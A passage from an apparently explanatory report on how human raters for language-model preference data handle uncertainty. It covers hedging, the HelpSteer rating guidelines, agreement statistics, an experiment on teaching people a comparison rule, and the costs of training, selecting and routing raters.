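An answer can also deserve to win for reasons unrelated to calibration, such as a clear explanation. Even a hedge is useful only in the right place. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which also appeared on some correct turns, had no significant effect.

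Users may dislike hedges even when the hedges help them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes one experiment in which first-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate but made users less willing to act on the model's answers. In another, users were more satisfied with plain advice than with hedged advice. Hosking and colleagues asked the raters who scored overall quality how happy they would be to receive each response, which encourages raters to prefer unhedged answers.

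### A simpler instruction, or checking the facts

A project could just tell raters not to penalise justified hedging. This instruction fits in one sentence, addresses the bias that Zhou and colleagues found, and works for hedges without numbers. But raters would still have to make the same judgment about X to decide whether a hedge is justified. The instruction also doesn't help them decide when a hedge is excessive, and some might start to reward every hedge.

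Checking the facts is better if the rater has time, because it also shows which claim is right. Once the truth is known, the Brier score ranks an unhedged right answer first (0), then a right answer given with 70% confidence (0.09), a wrong answer given with 70% confidence (0.49) and an unhedged wrong answer (1). Fein and colleagues use the same ranking as their standard for an unbiased reward model. The scoring prompts in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also cover whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness, but this criterion only helps a judge who knows what is correct.

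A chatbot can learn to be overconfident even when raters check facts perfectly, if the project stores hard labels. Suppose a chatbot is right about 70% of the questions of some kind, and neither it nor the reward model can distinguish these from the rest. Raters who check every fact will choose the flat "X" in the 70% of pairs where X is true, and "probably X, about 70%" in the other 30%. Every choice is correct, but the reward model ends up scoring the flat answer 0.85 higher, even though the chatbot should write "about 70%".

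This happens because a hard label gives the flat answer's small advantage when X is true (0.09) the same weight as the hedged answer's large advantage when X is false (0.51). The flat answer therefore wins overall once X is more than 50% likely, rather than 85%. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for a similar flaw. Raters who couldn't check X, but correctly put it at 70%, would choose the hedged answer every time. This is the best argument for the probability rule, though a project that checks facts can get the same benefit by weighting each pair by the difference in Brier scores, which would give the hedged answer 71% of the total weight.

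Zhou and colleagues proposed training raters to be aware of their bias against uncertainty, but did not test the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gave people written criteria for comparing how two versions of an assistant express uncertainty, including whether the wording helps users decide how much to rely on an answer. No published study seems to have compared raters with and without such training, or measured how the difference affects a model trained on their ratings. A basic test would need only pairs of responses to questions with known answers, differing only in their hedging, and a control group of raters without the training.

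## What raters of language models are told and taught

Nvidia's guidelines instruct raters to prefer the response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. This doesn't help with the canal question, which has a definite answer that the rater doesn't know. Published guidelines let raters who are unsure of such a fact search the internet, follow a tie-breaking rule or skip the task. None of the guidelines discussed here teaches raters to state probabilities, start from base rates or give ranges. Most developers publish little about how they instruct raters, so some may teach these skills privately.

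### What an unsure rater can do

OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers encouraged them to give equal ranks to answers of similar quality. A tie is an obvious choice for a rater who can't decide, but also for one who is certain that two answers are equally good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, describes "a vast space of options" for designing rating forms.

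*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta required raters to pick one answer and then grade how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". The lowest grade lets raters express doubt but doesn't separate it from a tiny difference.

The most detailed public guidelines come from a team at Nvidia. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer separately from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They also compared answers in pairs, and these comparisons became the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection with revised guidelines.

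| Project | Form of the judgment | Options for an unsure rater |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ranking of several answers | Give two answers the same rank |
| Llama 2 | Four grades, no ties | Choose "negligibly better/ unsure" |
| HelpSteer2 | Separate scores from 0 to 4 | Mark the correctness score "Not confident/Unsure" |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three grades, no ties | Search the internet, and prefer the shorter answer if tied |
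| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three grades, no ties | Search the internet, and slightly prefer the shorter answer if tied |

Wang and colleagues barred ties from HelpSteer2-Preference to make raters commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. There is some evidence that this worked. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But some of this consistency may come from the instruction to pick the shorter answer, since three raters with no preference would vote unanimously if they all followed it. The instruction may usefully offset raters' usual liking for long answers, but votes based on it reflect the project's preference rather than the raters' own.

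The order of the answers may also influence raters who have to choose between them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the overall verdict slightly favoured the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Stronger preferences were more evenly split, with 23.1% for the second answer and 21.7% for the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters favoured whichever answer they had read last. The imbalance is mostly in the slight preferences, which fits the reading-order explanation a little better, though a small difference between the models could produce the same pattern.

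Ties still appeared in the data even though raters weren't allowed to choose them. If two raters slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average grade rounds to zero, which is effectively a tie. In about 7.6% of the written reasons, the rater didn't say that one answer was better, and in some of these the rater wrote that the two were equal.

Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. They were instructed to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that", and to open with a set phrase stating that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. This keeps the text uniform but discourages "I think", the most natural way to admit doubt.

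Having to write a reason might make raters choose more carefully, but none of the Nvidia papers compares raters who wrote reasons with raters who didn't. The reasons were not much use as training data. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained only to name the better answer.

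Searching the internet is the most useful option when raters doubt a fact, since it would settle the canal question in seconds. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could use a search engine but not an AI chatbot. However, telling raters to check facts doesn't ensure that they do it well. Hosking and colleagues' raters were told to check facts and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

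Projects also keep many doubtful cases away from raters. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters had to flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions about events after July 2024, and code they weren't hired to judge. This avoids a lot of guessing but removes some of the questions where a chatbot most needs to express doubt well.

HelpSteer2's confidence question came closest to asking for a probability. Raters could say they were very confident, somewhat confident or unsure about an answer's correctness, and the guidelines reserved "unsure" for cases where they couldn't verify key information. With enough items with known answers, the researchers could have worked out how often "somewhat confident" raters were right. But the reward models they describe were trained only to predict the quality scores, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines have no confidence question.

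### How the HelpSteer projects choose and train raters

For *HelpSteer*, the first project in the series, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) hired about 200 people in the United States through the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first did trial assignments, including a test of English. Those who passed took a course on the task that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Their guidelines defined every score on every scale and included some worked examples. Only one person rated each response, but at least two others reviewed the rating.

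HelpSteer2 kept most of this process but used about 1,000 raters and assigned three to each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Raters also scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues say gave "more calibrated" scores. They mean that the scores were consistent with each other, so that a much better answer got a much higher score, not that probabilities matched success rates.

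HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and again three to five of them judged each pair. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. This expertise lets a number theorist, for example, recognise when the Sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong algorithm, which calibration courses don't teach.

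How labelling companies train raters may also affect how strongly raters state their preferences. Scale AI's raters for HelpSteer3-Preference mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while raters from a second company, Translated, gave more hedged judgments on the multilingual questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection.

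Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose grades clustered around zero as Translated's did. The coding prompts got strong judgments even though they came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. Scale AI may have changed its training between the projects, or the new guidelines may have had an effect, since they tied each grade to a difference in helpfulness scores. In any case, a developer who gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better", as the scaled loss does, should find out what raters learned about using those grades.

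### Clearer guidelines or filtering?

Raters' agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 in the first round of ratings to 0.706, which looks like a success for clearer instructions. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the gaps between ratings are squared, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

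| Quality | First ratings | Gain from several improvements | Gain from removing disputed tasks | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

Wang and colleagues made several changes before the second measurement. They clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether a coherence score should take earlier parts of the conversation into account. When an answer had five ratings, they kept only the three that agreed most. Scale AI reviewed the ratings and removed those from people whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues credit these efforts together and don't report how much each contributed.

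In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues link the whole increase (to 0.706) to making sure that raters interpreted the guidelines correctly, and they list selecting the closest three ratings as a later step. The paper gives a different and more detailed explanation, so the slides probably simplify what happened.

Selection could explain much of the rise. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so if each had either three or five, about a fifth had five. These were the answers on which the first three raters had disagreed most, and large disagreements affect kappa most. If the first three raters score an answer 1, 1 and 4, and the two extra raters give it 1 and 2, the project keeps the three 1s. This turns a large disagreement into perfect agreement even though no rater has learned anything.

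In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments on each task and dropped tasks where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 when they also dropped preferences that averaged out to zero. The gain from filtering alone was larger than the whole rise from 0.465 to 0.706.

Filtering probably explains only part of the rise in agreement for HelpSteer2. The final step, which removed tasks with disputed helpfulness scores, raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085 but agreement on verbosity by only 0.012. The earlier changes had raised agreement on verbosity by 0.194. If the researchers chose the closest three ratings by their helpfulness scores, that choice should also have had little effect on agreement on verbosity. Most of the gain in verbosity agreement would then have come from clearer guidelines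 or from removing unreliable raters. The published figures don't show more exactly how much each change contributed.

Raters who share a bias agree with each other, so higher agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy. A better test is whether the data produce a better reward model. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and answers from stronger models, so this comparison doesn't show what effect the changes to the rating process had. To produce HelpSteer2, the researchers and Scale AI had to discard about half of the ratings they had collected.

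### Teaching people a rule in a simple game

The experiment closest to training raters for RLHF used a computer game instead of chatbot answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught people a rule for comparing two paths in the game, then tested whether they followed it and what a computer could learn from their choices.

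In the game, a delivery van moves around a grid. A normal move loses one point, a coin gains one, reaching the destination gains 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants saw two short paths, usually of three moves each, and chose the better one. They could compare the points earned so far on each path (the "partial return") or the highest final scores still possible after each path. In this game, the second method is equivalent to comparing "regret", which is how much each path loses relative to the best possible play.

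Suppose path A collects a coin but ends eight moves from the destination, while path B collects nothing and ends two moves away:

| | Points so far | Most that the van can still earn | Highest possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 40 |
| Path B | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 |

Someone who counts points so far chooses A, and someone who looks ahead chooses B. An algorithm that learns from these choices has to assume which rule people follow. If it assumes they count points but they actually look ahead, it may learn the wrong values for coins and destinations.

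In the main training experiment, the researchers compared two taught groups with a control group, each with ten people. Everyone learned how the game worked. One taught group then learned to calculate the points so far, and the other learned to calculate the highest possible final score, with feedback on their calculations. Both taught groups compared six pairs of paths without guidance, saw a worked example of the rule, and compared six more pairs with feedback. They then learned which mistakes to avoid and practised on another six. Afterwards, all three groups judged 50 new pairs without feedback.

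The researchers also tried showing people the relevant number on the screen, changing only the question, and testing the taught rule in a different game. The percentages show how often people's choices matched the rule:

| Method | Rule | People (method / control) | Match in control group | Match with method | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Points so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
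| Number on screen | Look ahead | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Points so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Look ahead | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Look ahead | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question only | Points so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
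| New question only | Look ahead | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The group trained to count points judged the paths in line with the rule 22 percentage points more often than the control group, even though its members said they agreed with the rule only about half the time (an average of 4.2 on a seven-point scale). People can evidently learn to apply a project's standard in place of their own. That is fine when raters stand in for the designers, but a problem when they are supposed to represent the public.

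The training may explain only part of the improvement, because the taught groups also answered a different question. The control group was asked which path they preferred, while people taught to count points were asked which path had "the highest score so far". The gain from teaching people to look ahead, about seven points, is less certain because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on hundreds of choices from only ten people per group, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

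Uneven exclusions weaken that comparison further. The researchers replaced anyone who failed their checks of attention and understanding, which removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group that counted points, but only 1 of 11 from the group that looked ahead.

### When better-trained people gave worse results

The researchers also had a computer learn the value of coins, roads and destinations from people's choices, then play the game using those values. The computer played almost perfectly more often when it learned from the group trained to look ahead than when it learned from the control group. It did so less often when it learned from the group trained to count points, even though that group followed its rule much more closely than the control group did. The paper's conclusion states that all the training improved the learned values, but its summary of the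 results lists this case as an exception.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the problem to which paths were compared. Suppose the computer assumes that people count points, and both paths have three moves. Adding one point to the value of every move adds three points to both paths, so the difference between them stays the same, and people's choices can't be used to determine whether a move loses or earns a point. If the computer gives moves a positive value, the van will score best by driving around forever. Comparing a path that ends early with one that doesn't can settle this, but the randomly chosen paths included too few useful examples.

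To test this explanation, the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early. The computer then played well more often, whichever group's choices it used. So people had learned what they were taught, but the training failed to help because the dataset lacked comparisons that the algorithm needed. A language-model project could have a similar problem if it taught raters to give excellent probabilities and then converted those probabilities into hard labels.

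### A new game and a cheaper method

In the transfer test, new participants took the same course and then judged paths in a space game with different scores. Those taught to count the points scored so far applied that rule well in the new game, but teaching people to look ahead made no difference to their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people in the second group were tired after learning a harder rule and then a second game. They rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the group that counted points. They also felt less able to calculate the number their rule required.

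Fatigue may have contributed, but 2.4 is still towards the easy end of the scale. Another explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that people had little room to improve. Untrained people in the space game already matched the look-ahead rule 72.9% of the time, and people trained on that rule in the original game reached only 75.4%.

Changing the question took almost no effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" brought choices about ten points closer to the rule about points so far, roughly half the gain from training. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" didn't bring choices closer to the look-ahead rule. The learned rewards improved with both questions, but each group had nine people, and the researchers judged the rewards from graphs, without a statistical test.

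They also tried two new questions in a version of the game where tunnels moved the van to a random place. Neither question significantly increased agreement with its intended rule. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead brought people's answers closer to a different rule. A project that rewrites its question should therefore test the new wording before using it on thousands of pairs.

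None of this was probability training. People learned which quantity to compare, and every practice pair had a correct answer under the rule. They never stated how confident they were or saw how often they had been right at a given level of confidence. The researchers discarded "can't tell" responses.

Even so, the training seems to have reduced doubt. In 500 judgments each, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times, the group that looked ahead 9 times and the group that counted points 3 times. People who know exactly what to compare are less often unsure, but they may still be wrong about what matters.

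The two rules are of little use for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between them largely disappear when a model makes a single decision, such as writing one reply. They expect the approach to be more useful for tasks with many steps. For example, a rater who judges half an hour of an AI agent's work needs to know whether to reward the progress so far or the position the agent has reached.

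### Practising on shared examples

Workplace psychologists have much more experience teaching people to rate. For decades, researchers have compared ways to make managers' scores of their staff more accurate. In frame-of-reference training, trainees learn what each part of good performance means, then rate descriptions or films of people at work. They compare their scores with experts' scores and discuss why they differ. Rater error training instead warns people about common mistakes, such as giving everyone high marks or letting one strength influence every score.

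David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt reviewed these studies in 1994 and found that practice with shared examples of good and bad work improved accuracy the most, while warnings about rating errors did less. An updated review in 2012 also found that this practice helped. It makes sense that warnings do less, because a manager who hears that their marks are too generous can lower all of them without learning who deserves a low one. Calibration courses often have the same weakness, since they lower people's confidence without teaching them which answers to doubt.

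These studies are only moderately relevant to chatbots. They usually measure accuracy as closeness to experts' scores, so they are most relevant to raters who apply a company's standards and have little bearing on matters of taste. The HelpSteer course had some of the same elements, including definitions, scored examples and a test on 35 responses. Wang and colleagues don't say whether raters saw the correct scores and the reasons for them after the test. Without that feedback, the test could exclude weak candidates but would teach the others little.

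A rater who is 90% sure that the Panama Canal is longer than the Suez Canal could be taught the task with a few dozen pairs of answers in which the more fluent one was wrong, with an explanation of how to spot the error. The rater might then check the lengths and choose the Suez Canal. Probability training might only lower the rater's confidence from 90% to 60%, and the HelpSteer3 form has no field for recording it.

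## What training costs and how much noise it must remove

A project could add a probability field to its rating form and train raters to use it. If raters stay for weeks, the training would have to improve their labels only slightly to justify its cost, but if they leave after an hour, hardly any course could justify it. Calibration courses also mostly improve how well raters' confidence matches their accuracy, which hard labels don't record, and the project could spend the same money on other ways to make labels more accurate.

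### The price of a comparison

*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, an AITraining.jobs page that collects vacancies from dozens of platforms, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical rates of $35 to $150. One job evaluating prompts and responses, which is close to a rater's work, offered $40 to $70. People may earn less than advertised, but at $50 an hour a three-minute comparison costs roughly $2.50.

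Lambert gives about $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a smaller data contract. If it all went on raters' pay, it would buy 10,000 hours at $50 an hour, or 200,000 comparisons, though the labelling company's fee and quality checks would reduce that a good deal. A one-hour course for every rater would cost $5,000 if 100 raters did 2,000 comparisons each, but $500,000, as much as the whole contract, if 10,000 raters did 20 each.

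Some real projects are closer to the second case. HelpSteer3-Preference has a little over 40,000 pairs, each judged several times. Its 6,400 raters therefore averaged roughly 20 to 30 judgments each, although some probably did far more.

Raters can also lose work without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, describes a writer called Katya whose first project stopped two days after she started and never resumed.

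### Why accuracy counts by its square

Suppose a rater is right with probability a and makes errors at random, equally often in both directions. Score each click +1 if it names the better answer and −1 if it doesn't. The average score is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

The average score, 2a − 1, where a is the rater's accuracy, is 1 for a perfect rater, 0.4 for one who is right 70% of the time, and 0 for one who flips a coin. The random variation in an average of n clicks shrinks in proportion to √n, so if the average score halves, the project needs four times as many clicks to distinguish it as clearly from noise. A label's worth therefore grows roughly with (2a − 1)². At 70% accuracy this is 0.16, so about six such labels are worth as much as one perfect label. This is approximate because clicks also vary less as accuracy rises, which makes very accurate labels worth somewhat more.

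Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for training chatbots directly on preference pairs. With their method, the chatbot's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order

1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

where ε is the share of labels that record the wrong choice, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of pairs. Since ε is 1 − a, the first term is 1 / (2a − 1), and the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee again depends on the square.

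*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) shows that when raters differ in accuracy, a crowd's usefulness depends on the average of (2a − 1)² across its raters, where a is each rater's accuracy. If half the raters are right 90% of the time and the other half flip coins, the average is 0.32. That crowd is twice as useful as one in which everyone is right 70% of the time, provided the project can work out which raters to trust.

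### Two raters and a one-hour course

A course breaks even when the labels gain as much in worth as the project's costs rise:

((2a₁ − 1) / (2a₀ − 1))² = 1 + (training time / labelling time)

Here a₀ is accuracy before the course and a₁ is accuracy after it. Suppose a rater starts at 70% and takes three minutes per comparison, so an hour's course costs as much as 20 comparisons. For a rater who does 2,000 comparisons, the course raises costs by 1%, so the worth of each label must rise from 0.16 to 0.1616, which requires an accuracy of 70.1%. For a rater who does only 20, the course doubles costs, so the worth of each label must rise to 0.32, which requires an accuracy of 78.3%.

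One hour is too short for a proper calibration record if the practice items resemble the real work, because a rater can get through only 20 of them. A hundred practice pairs take five hours:

| Comparisons the rater will do | Accuracy needed after a one-hour course | Accuracy needed after a five-hour course |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| 2,000 | 70.1% | 70.5% |

The model assumes that raters earn the same for training as for labelling, that they work no slower afterwards, that the effect lasts, and that the project could otherwise spend the money on equally useful new pairs. It also assumes that errors are random, since extra labels don't reduce a bias that raters share.

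The assumption that raters err equally in both directions is doubtful too. *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) examined seven sets of two-way labels, such as whether a tweet is positive or whether an image shows a certain bird. In every set, people's accuracy depended on which answer was correct. For the bird images, the typical gap between a person's accuracy on the two answers was 41 percentage points, when chance alone would have produced about 6. A single figure of 70% can therefore hide two very different error rates, so the table is only a rough guide to the size of the required gain.

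### Five extra seconds

Stating a probability adds time to every label. If it adds five seconds, a two-second image label takes three and a half times as long, and a rater who starts at 70% accuracy would have to reach 87% to make up for it. The 32-second labels for blurry photographs were an extreme case. On a three-minute comparison, five seconds adds less than 3% to the time, and the rater would only have to reach 70.3%.

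Over 2,000 comparisons, those seconds still add up to 2.8 hours, more than the one-hour course itself. A fuller bill for one rater's place, again with 2,000 comparisons and 100 hours of labelling, might look like this:

| Cost | Hours of rater's pay |
|---|---|
| Five-hour course | 5.0 |
| Course for a replacement, if half the raters leave midway | 2.5 |
| Five half-hour refreshers | 2.5 |
| Share of 150 known-answer items | 1.2 |
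| Five extra seconds per label | 2.8 |
| Total | 14.0 |

The fourth row assumes that each item takes 12 minutes of a specialist's time at $200 an hour and that 100 raters share the items. With ten raters, the figure would be 12 hours. Developers may also have to replace the items often, because a new model may make different mistakes and, as Lambert explains, preference data works best when the answers come from the current family of models.

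Even at this price, training only has to raise accuracy from 70% to 71.4% to justify its cost. But a rise that small is hard to detect. A project would need roughly 17,000 known-answer labels from trained raters, and as many from untrained ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What calibration adds when accuracy stays the same

No study has shown that calibration courses reliably make people right more often, and the intelligence analysts' accuracy fell slightly after their course. If training leaves accuracy unchanged (a₁ = a₀), the course never breaks even on hard labels, however cheap it is, so any gain has to come from soft labels.

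Rater B from the first section shows how large that gain could be. B is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the rest, or 70% overall, so B's hard labels are worth 0.16 each. A soft label of p acts like a vote of strength 2p − 1, so a label of 90% has strength 0.8 and a label of 50% has strength 0. If B's probabilities are well calibrated, the average worth is (0.8² + 0²) / 2 = 0.32, so recording B's doubt is as good as doubling the number of hard labels.

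However, B could already tell the two kinds of pair apart, so most of this gain needs no course. B's only fault was to say 95% and 55% instead of 90% and 50%. When stated and true strengths differ, the worth is approximately

(average of stated strength × true strength)² / average of (stated strength)²

For B's uncorrected labels, this is 0.36² / 0.41 = 0.316. Perfect calibration training would raise it to 0.32, a gain of about 1.2%. At that rate, a one-hour course would make up for the hour it takes after about 1,600 comparisons.

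Calibration matters more when raters are overconfident to different degrees. Suppose two raters say 90% every time, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their labels are worth 0.25 on average as stated and 0.34 once calibrated. This 36% gain makes up for the same course after 56 comparisons each. Recalibration can provide the same gain without a course. The approximation works best for pairs that are close in quality, which are also the pairs raters are unsure about.

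### More raters or more pairs?

A project could instead pay several people to judge each pair. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. That is almost exactly the accuracy that justified doubling the cost, but using three raters triples the cost. The combined label is worth 0.32, while three labels on different pairs are worth 0.48 in total.

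Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a version of this for a related problem, finding the better of two classifiers with a limited budget for test labels. If raters are right with probability q, a majority of three strengthens the signal by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q)

Taking the majority vote of three labels per item improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items once each improves it by √3, or about 1.73, so one label per item is better for comparing two classifiers. Exceptions include cases where unlabelled items are expensive and cases where label errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

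Dorner and Hardt's proof is about testing models, and the evidence on training them is mixed. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) trained decision trees on 12 datasets with artificial random label errors. When labels were only 60% accurate and a new item cost three times as much as a label, five labels per item beat one on almost every dataset. When labels were 80% accurate, new items were free and there were few examples to begin with, single labels did better in the case they illustrate. Dorner and Hardt cite later work in which single labels on more items were also better for fine-tuning language models when the label errors were realistic.

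Chatbot comparisons seem closer to the conditions that favour labelling new pairs over relabelling old ones. A developer can generate two more answers cheaply, while a second rater needs another three minutes to read the old ones. Repeated labels are still useful for measuring disagreement and finding unreliable raters.

If a project collects several votes per item, it should normally train on all of them. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds, in a simple statistical model, that training on the majority vote instead increases the variance of the trained model's estimates by a factor that grows with √m, where m is the number of votes per item. The trained model also learns how likely the majority is to be right instead of how likely one person is. With nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, it would learn about 90%.

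### Selecting raters and hiring experts

Suppose half of the applicants for a project are right 80% of the time and half are right 60% of the time. A test of 50 known-answer pairs with a pass mark of 35 would admit 97% of the better group and 10% of the worse one. Those who passed would be right 78% of the time on average, which would double the value of a hard label. The test takes two and a half hours, and the project would have to test almost two applicants for each one it hired, so testing would cost 4.7 hours' pay per hire. The project would recover that cost after each hired rater had made about 94 comparisons.

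That is far more efficient than any calibration course, but real applicants may differ less in skill. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that most workers in their datasets were about equally good, and that exceptionally reliable ones played no significant part. Those tasks were simple, and skill probably varies more on questions about number theory. Karger and colleagues add that passing an entrance exam doesn't guarantee that people will try hard afterwards.

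Experts cost more, but the square rule can justify a high price. A specialist who is right 95% of the time produces labels worth 0.81, about five times as much as those of a 70% rater. If both work at the same speed, a project that pays ordinary raters $50 an hour could pay the specialist up to about $250. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, median rates for law, medicine and finance work open to people in the US run from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an even higher rate for attorneys. By this measure, only some experts are worth their rates. The exception is when ordinary raters all share the same wrong belief, because then no number of them can replace the expert.

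The right mix of good and weak labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at $1 with weak ones at $0.10 for fine-tuning models on five binary classification tasks. With $64 or less, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and about $1,000, a mixture did best, and above that weak labels were no longer worth buying. Those prices are arbitrary, but a project with $500,000 may well be past the point where weak labels help.

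### Paying for careful work

Some of a rater's errors come from inattention, which neither a probability course nor subject knowledge fixes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The coin flips multiply the strength of the labels' signal by η and the labels' value by η², so if η is 80%, the labels are worth only 64% as much as careful ones. Getting this rater to pay attention every time would be like collecting 56% more labels.

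Careless raters are hard to identify. If 52% of careful people would choose A, a careful rater's choice looks almost the same as a coin flip. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels to judge reasonably reliably whether the rater is careless. They suggest showing raters some pairs twice instead. If careful raters would choose the same answer both times on 95% of repeated pairs, a rater who is careful on only 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest would do so on 86%.

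They then compare two ways to tie pay to this measure: a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the rate of agreement. Under either scheme, the project can never do quite as well as if it could see the rater's effort directly. With four times as many repeated pairs, this shortfall falls to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to about half under the bonus. The results assume idealised raters who weigh effort against income, but real raters might learn to look consistent without taking more care.

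Higher pay alone may not help. Karger and colleagues cite experiments on a crowdsourcing site where paying more made people work faster but no better.

### Sending on only the doubtful pairs

A project could train only a few raters and send them the pairs that others find doubtful. For the earlier pool of 10,000 raters who do 20 comparisons each, a five-hour course for everyone would cost $2.5 million. If a fifth of the pairs are doubtful, 20 trained raters could judge all 40,000 of them, at 2,000 each, and their training would cost $5,000. They would also practise on the same kind of difficult pair that they later label, which matters because calibration training can do harm when the difficulty changes.

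The second judgments would cost another $100,000, so they have to be worth more than anything else that money could buy. By the square rule, a second label on a doubtful pair is worth more than a label on a fresh pair only if trained raters are right more often on doubtful pairs than ordinary raters are on average pairs. Subject knowledge or time to search for facts could make them that accurate, but a course that only teaches them to report 55% confidence could not.

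Sheng and colleagues compared ways of choosing which items to label again. When labels were 60% accurate, spreading the extra labels evenly gave models an average accuracy of 73.7% across the 12 datasets. Choosing the items whose correct label was most uncertain given the existing votes raised this to 76.4%, and also considering the model's uncertainty raised it to 79.5%. A cruder method, which considered only how evenly the votes were split, eventually did worse than spreading labels evenly because it kept selecting a few disputed items and never rechecked those on which everyone had agreed on the wrong answer.

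*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated a method that stops buying labels for an image once confidence in the image's label is high enough. The method could label about 23% to 50% more images for the same money.

Routing has limits, though. Karger and colleagues prove that choosing questions as the answers come in helps little if all items are equally difficult and workers can't be rehired. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) extends the analysis to items that differ in difficulty, where the cost of a given accuracy depends on the items as well as the crowd. A project therefore needs trained raters who stay and some way to recognise difficult pairs. It should also send the trained raters a random sample of the pairs that nobody doubts, because these include the ones that most raters confidently get wrong.

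### Costs outside the budget

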